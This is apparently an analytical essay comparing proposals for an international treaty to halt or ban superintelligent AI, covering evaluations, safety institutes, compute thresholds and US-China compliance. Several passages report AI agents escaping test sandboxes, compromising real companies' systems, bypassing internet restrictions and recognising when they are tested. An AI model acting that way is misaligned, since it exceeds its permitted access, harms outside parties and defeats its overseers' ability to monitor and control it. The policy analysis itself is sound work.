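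A laboratory would probably struggle to demonstrate any of these figures. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that an annual risk is below 1 in 50,000 would take about 150,000 model-years without a failure. Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty, so they calculate the risk from the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. An AI model has no comparable parts with measured failure rates, so the figure in a safety case would mostly be somebody's judgement. Barten's use of "say" suggests that he meant the number as an illustration, and it works better as one than as a legal limit.

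### Whether testers can see the line coming

Barten acknowledged in TIME that it would remain difficult to decide how close is too close. He left the decision to the AI safety institutes because somebody has to make it and they have the most relevant expertise. One online reader called the article's title clickbait because it promised a solution, while the article left the institutes to work out the crucial details later. The Observatory replied that TIME had chosen the title, and changed it for its own post. It said it wanted to outline a solution, and accepted that others would have to fill in a lot, including when to pause. That is a fair answer about the title, but the treaty can't work unless the institutes can determine how close is too close.

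Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that they can't do so yet. They describe evaluation as an immature science in which rewording a question can significantly alter a model's score, and nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. They also quote the British institute's statement that its tests cannot act as a "certification" that a system is safe.

Experts even disagree about which test results to trust. The paper cites Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless. A model that answers biology questions correctly, for example, may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that could persuade a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether amateurs do better with the model's help. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, write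 that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, because it may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. They conclude that any decision based on such tests needs a large safety margin. For the treaty, this would mean halting well before the evidence looked alarming, when a halt is hardest to defend politically.

A simpler rule, such as a red line, would need less judgement. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed on whether governments should set red lines for AI that does research by itself. One pointed out that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about. Another, who had worked at a leading laboratory, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Barten chose to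 rely on judgement instead. This allows a response to dangers that nobody wrote into the treaty, but governments and companies can put pressure on the people making the decision.

Testing has become harder since he wrote. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published in December 2026, reports on properties that people rely on to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The British institute had tracked these properties in new models before their release, and many are weakening, some faster than it expected. Bengio and colleagues had warned that advanced models might behave differently when tested, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, describes more signs that the model recognised tests. An institute could then pass a model that behaves well only when it is being tested.

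The tests can be dangerous too. In August the British AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, though this was not part of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and by 1 October it had tightened its controls enough to resume most of its work, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If the treaty had been in force, a developer might have had to wait for the testers during the pause or go on training without them.

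At the end of November the institute wrote to the prime minister that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though this was highly uncertain. It also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Barten hoped the institutes would give this kind of warning, but it would not clearly trigger his treaty. The paper's provisions require the institute to find fault with a particular model, and the institute was describing where the whole field is heading.

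### What has become of the institutes

Barten also trusted the institutes because they are public, and therefore independent of the mostly private laboratories. They are still publicly owned, but that does not show that they are independent of governments, and they need the laboratories' cooperation to get access to the models.

Britain's institute is the strongest of them. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it remains part of the science ministry. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance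 Approach Needs a Second Act*. The Observatory's treaty would make audits compulsory, so a company could not simply refuse one.

But the institute's role is growing. Andy Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries and asked it to publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The latest budget put another £500 million into cyber defences, the protection of public services and the testing of advanced AI, though the announcement doesn't give the institute's share.

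The American institute has fared much worse. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that Arvind Raman, the head of the centre's parent agency, took over as acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

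Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

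Barten listed China among the countries with an institute, but four months later Scholefield and colleagues found no official Chinese institute, only five organisations that together do similar work, including the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In February 2025 a group of Chinese organisations had presented a joint body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The treaty would need a Chinese body whose verdict can stop a training run, and it is unclear which of these would have that role.

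Britain's strength can't make up for the weakness of the American centre. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, because companies and governments won't share their secrets with foreigners. They therefore want the institutes to recognise each other's results. China would then have to accept the American centre's finding that an American model is safe, and the United States would have to accept the findings of a Chinese body that it didn't choose and can't inspect.

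## Where the plans part, and whether states would keep to them

### Ban now or halt later

Under either plan, governments would track chips, examine the largest models and be ready to stop a training run. The plans differ mainly on when to stop. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti urged governments to ban superintelligence at once "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

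The hurry follows from Miotti's earlier point that inspectors can watch dangerous projects only while those projects need large data centres. For now, one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company builds. But in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, and that even terrorists might eventually build superintelligence.

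This is a strong argument for starting to monitor now, but the Observatory's treaty would do that too. The argument supports an immediate ban only if a later warning would come too late or governments would ignore it.

The Observatory's best argument is that a conditional duty is easier to accept, because a sceptical government has to give up little at first. But that is only because the duty is deferred, and it would take effect when AI is most valuable and each country most fears that its rival is about to win.

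Events in 2026 offer some evidence on whether halts follow warnings. That summer, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its own safety rules.

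OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) on its latest models for two weeks. It also paused its largest training run, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Under the new procedures, staff must pause a run if they cannot dismiss an alert within 30 minutes, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

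In a similar incident about a month later, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

The warnings did quickly lead to halts, but OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart, and neither pause bound its competitors. After the first pause, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, though both Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their own models reached real organisations during tests, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to prove its safeguards, because a company that holds back alone can lose ground. These events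 support the Observatory's hope that people will stop when they are frightened, as well as both groups' view that voluntary restraint is not enough.

It offers less evidence about how governments would act. The nearest example came earlier in the year. By Miotti's account, the Trump administration barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and the company had to disable both. Washington can evidently act fast, but it was restricting access to powerful models rather than stopping the development of better ones.

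A government that didn't want to halt could also dispute the warning. OpenAI could still shut its models down, so neither incident was a full loss of control. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that "rogue" makes software sound human and obscures the real issues. States would have this argument after every incident under a conditional treaty, but only once, before signing, under a ban.

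Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors propose a middle course. They want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries advance slowly and disclose nearly everything except their models' weights, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This would give the institutes more time to recognise a warning, but states would have to accept the disadvantages of restraint from the start, as they would under a ban.

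The best evidence for the Observatory's position would be a government ordering its own leading company to stop training after an incident like these. If a worse incident passed without such an order, Miotti's case would be much stronger.

### Does training compute still track danger?

PauseAI sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, the same level as ControlAI's training licence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, proposes much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a treaty that would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². It would also forbid more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training, the further training that refines a finished model.

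Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be catastrophic. People could keep using existing models, but they couldn't train a new one with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Better algorithms weaken any such limit over time. If efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, so *r* is about 2.8. Their range of five to 14 months puts *r* between 1.8 and 5.3.

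| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after 2 years | FLOP needed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²¹ |

The common assumption that efficiency triples each year is therefore reasonable, but the estimate is based on models released up to 2023. AI now does much of the research, so the current rate may well be higher.

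A treaty could respond by lowering its thresholds. MIRI's treaty has a technical body for this, whose director could make emergency changes for up to 30 days without the member states' approval, according to MIRI's *Summary*. If efficiency tripled every year, the body would have to cut the 10²⁴ limit to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years to keep out the same models.

That would be hard to enforce. The treaty covers groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Each H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that:

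16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

An unmonitored group of chips this size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a week to reach 4 × 10²¹. Lowering the limit therefore works only while a forbidden training run needs more chips than a violator can hide. MIRI would also restrict research into more efficient training, which is the reason the limit would need lowering, but this means policing what scientists study. ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs would slow this research, but people could still do it without AI.

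Inference compute, which developers use after training, is a separate problem. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference compute. A training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover this model.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a MIRI fellowship project, checked this against published test results. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the token counts give a ratio of only 14. If the same ratio held for each tenfold step, making up for a thousandfold difference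 in training would take about 3,000 or 16,000 times as many tokens, depending on which ratio is right; Ord's figure of 10,000 is between the two.

The two therefore roughly agree on the exchange rate but disagree about how far it holds. Ruiloba Portilla found that the gains from extra work level off in every period studied, and that models with more training scored higher however long the others worked. A small model probably can't make up a thousandfold difference by working longer. But the amount of extra work that helps has generally grown, and the data are too limited to show whether the exchange rate is changing.

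Ord's other concern, which is harder to dismiss, is that a developer could let a model work for a long time on hard problems, train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and then repeat this. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, and within three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Ord thinks the method may not work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe whether companies were using it, but found that the cost of running models to a given standard had fallen about 73-fold a year, which makes the method much cheaper to try.

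According to Ord, the EU counts inference during training towards its threshold, but its oversight starts only when a company puts the model on the European market. ControlAI's licence and the Observatory's tests would both apply earlier, so either could catch such a project if the treaty counted all the computation used in it.

Neither writer would abandon thresholds. Ord suggests a lower one for models trained to reason at length, or tests of what a model can do with plenty of inference compute. A second threshold would complicate the rules, and the tests would depend on the same imperfect evaluations as the Observatory's treaty. Training compute is becoming a poor way to judge which models are safe, though it is still useful for deciding which to inspect first.

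### Should an international laboratory be exempt?

ControlAI would let GUARD, its proposed joint laboratory, do research forbidden to companies. The Observatory proposes no such exemption.

A reader of Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft objected to letting the joint laboratory, then called MAGIC, cross a limit that binds everyone else. The reader argued that if the limit is so low that crossing it is certainly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own projects. If it is high enough to leave doubt, crossing it is dangerous for the joint laboratory too, because official control doesn't make an uncontrollable system any safer. The reader also thought that people could accept a rule with no exceptions, but not one that lets a favoured group build what others may not.

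The political point is persuasive, but the technical one overlooks models whose danger depends on how careful the laboratory is. Governments similarly let a few secure laboratories handle viruses that they would never allow in an ordinary one. GUARD could be safer than a company for developing models that good security can contain, but not for developing a system that no security can contain. ControlAI says GUARD would stop short of superintelligence, but until scientists can predict a model's abilities before training it, GUARD can't be sure where to stop.

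The 2026 escapes count against the exemption, since OpenAI had money, skilled staff and strong reasons to contain its models. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards for its tests.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks a ban would lead to such a laboratory whether or not its supporters want one. He was responding to a 2025 open letter that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Ball asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence can be built safely without building it. In his view, governments would then need an approved place to build it, and would control superintelligence as well as armies and police forces.

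Miotti would answer that Phase 2 is meant to produce a theory that lets scientists prove a design safe in advance. If no such theory appears, ControlAI must choose between a permanent ban and the experiment that Ball predicts. The Observatory faces the same choice once a halt begins, and its plan includes neither a laboratory nor a procedure for ending the halt.

Under MIRI's more limited solution, a technical body could authorise particular training runs for safety research or medicine, deciding each case separately instead of granting a standing exemption. By contrast, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a joint project to build human-level AI, with a draft treaty to establish it. To help settle the matter, states could give a joint laboratory models that companies are already allowed to train, and see whether it contains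 them better than the companies do.

### Would the United States and China sign and comply?

A treaty needs both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Another entrant in Apart Research's policy sprint examined how *A Narrow Path* would work in China and found four weak points. The first is the independent regulator, because Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and often enforce rules in bursts driven by political priorities. The entrant would give up on independence and aim for competence and openness to inspection. The model is China's nuclear industry, whose regulators sit within party-led ministries but work with inspectors from the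 International Atomic Energy Agency.

Local officials are another weakness because they gain from growth and prestige, and so have reason to protect a successful AI company from inspectors. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams. The reviewer recommends central inspection for AI too, perhaps with international experts who would provide training and equipment while observing local officials.

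Companies may also evade the rules, because many Chinese technology firms have weak internal oversight and compete fiercely on thin margins. The reviewer suggests monitoring chips more closely and giving a role to companies' existing party committees. These measures might work while the party wants the treaty to succeed, but the committees would make evasion easier if the party changed its mind.

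That last possibility is the most serious. The threat of losing foreign chips can deter China from breaking an agreement only until it can make enough good ones at home. The reviewer therefore wants *A Narrow Path* to offer rewards from the start, such as access to chips, senior roles in GUARD and a share of the profits from safe AI, instead of leaving them to Phase 1.

Much of this applies to the United States as well. It already designs the leading chips, and its own testing centre has moved closer to the White House. The reviewer thought the American government and companies might currently be the greater obstacle.

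MIRI's treaty is tougher on states that leave or cheat. A state would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. As a last resort, members could attack a facility that was building it. This would make cheating riskier, but a government that doubts superintelligence is dangerous is unlikely to sign a treaty that permits strikes on its data centres.

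The money at stake makes agreement even harder. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher compares AI with CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He puts the CFC market at about $10 billion when states agreed to phase the chemicals out, and the stock market value of Nvidia alone at $4 trillion. Comparing annual sales with a company's value exaggerates the difference, but the AI industry is plainly far larger.

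Some scholars would therefore aim lower. Klein and Patrick, in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), expect a patchwork of overlapping institutions and agreements. Roberts and colleagues, in *Global AI governance* (2024), think it more realistic to strengthen existing bodies than to create a powerful new one. Non-binding agreements are quicker to reach and easier to revise, which suits a fast-changing technology. They can also build habits of cooperation, and MIRI's path to a treaty begins with voluntary commitments. But non-binding agreements do little to ease the fear that a rival will continue developing AI in secret, which is the main reason to want a treaty.

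Others reject the premise. Yann LeCun compares such worries to worrying about turbojet safety before anyone had built a turbojet, which implies that a treaty would regulate something that does not exist. His comparison is harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into real companies' systems, though those incidents do not show that a system could escape human control for good. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. That is a good reason to distrust the industry's account of the risk, and perhaps also a reason to let public institutes assess the risk.

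For now the American government prefers voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The audits resemble one part of the Observatory's treaty, but the accord binds no other country.

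A treaty that banned superintelligence would need a very careful definition, because the US administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban and wants the government to work with other countries to extend it worldwide, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

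At the United Nations in September 2026, world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. On behalf of the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent and required practical solutions.

China's official position is more supportive of international institutions. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said that AI should always remain under human control and supported UN talks on an international body to govern it. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither proposal commits China to halt anything. In *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, Parekh (2026) finds that the heads of Chinese AI companies have not published warnings like those of their American counterparts, although China's leadership has acknowledged the risks.

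The 2023 initiative also opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt the AI supply chain. Miotti counts on Western control of that supply chain to enforce a ban, so China would have to accept a form of pressure it has already condemned.
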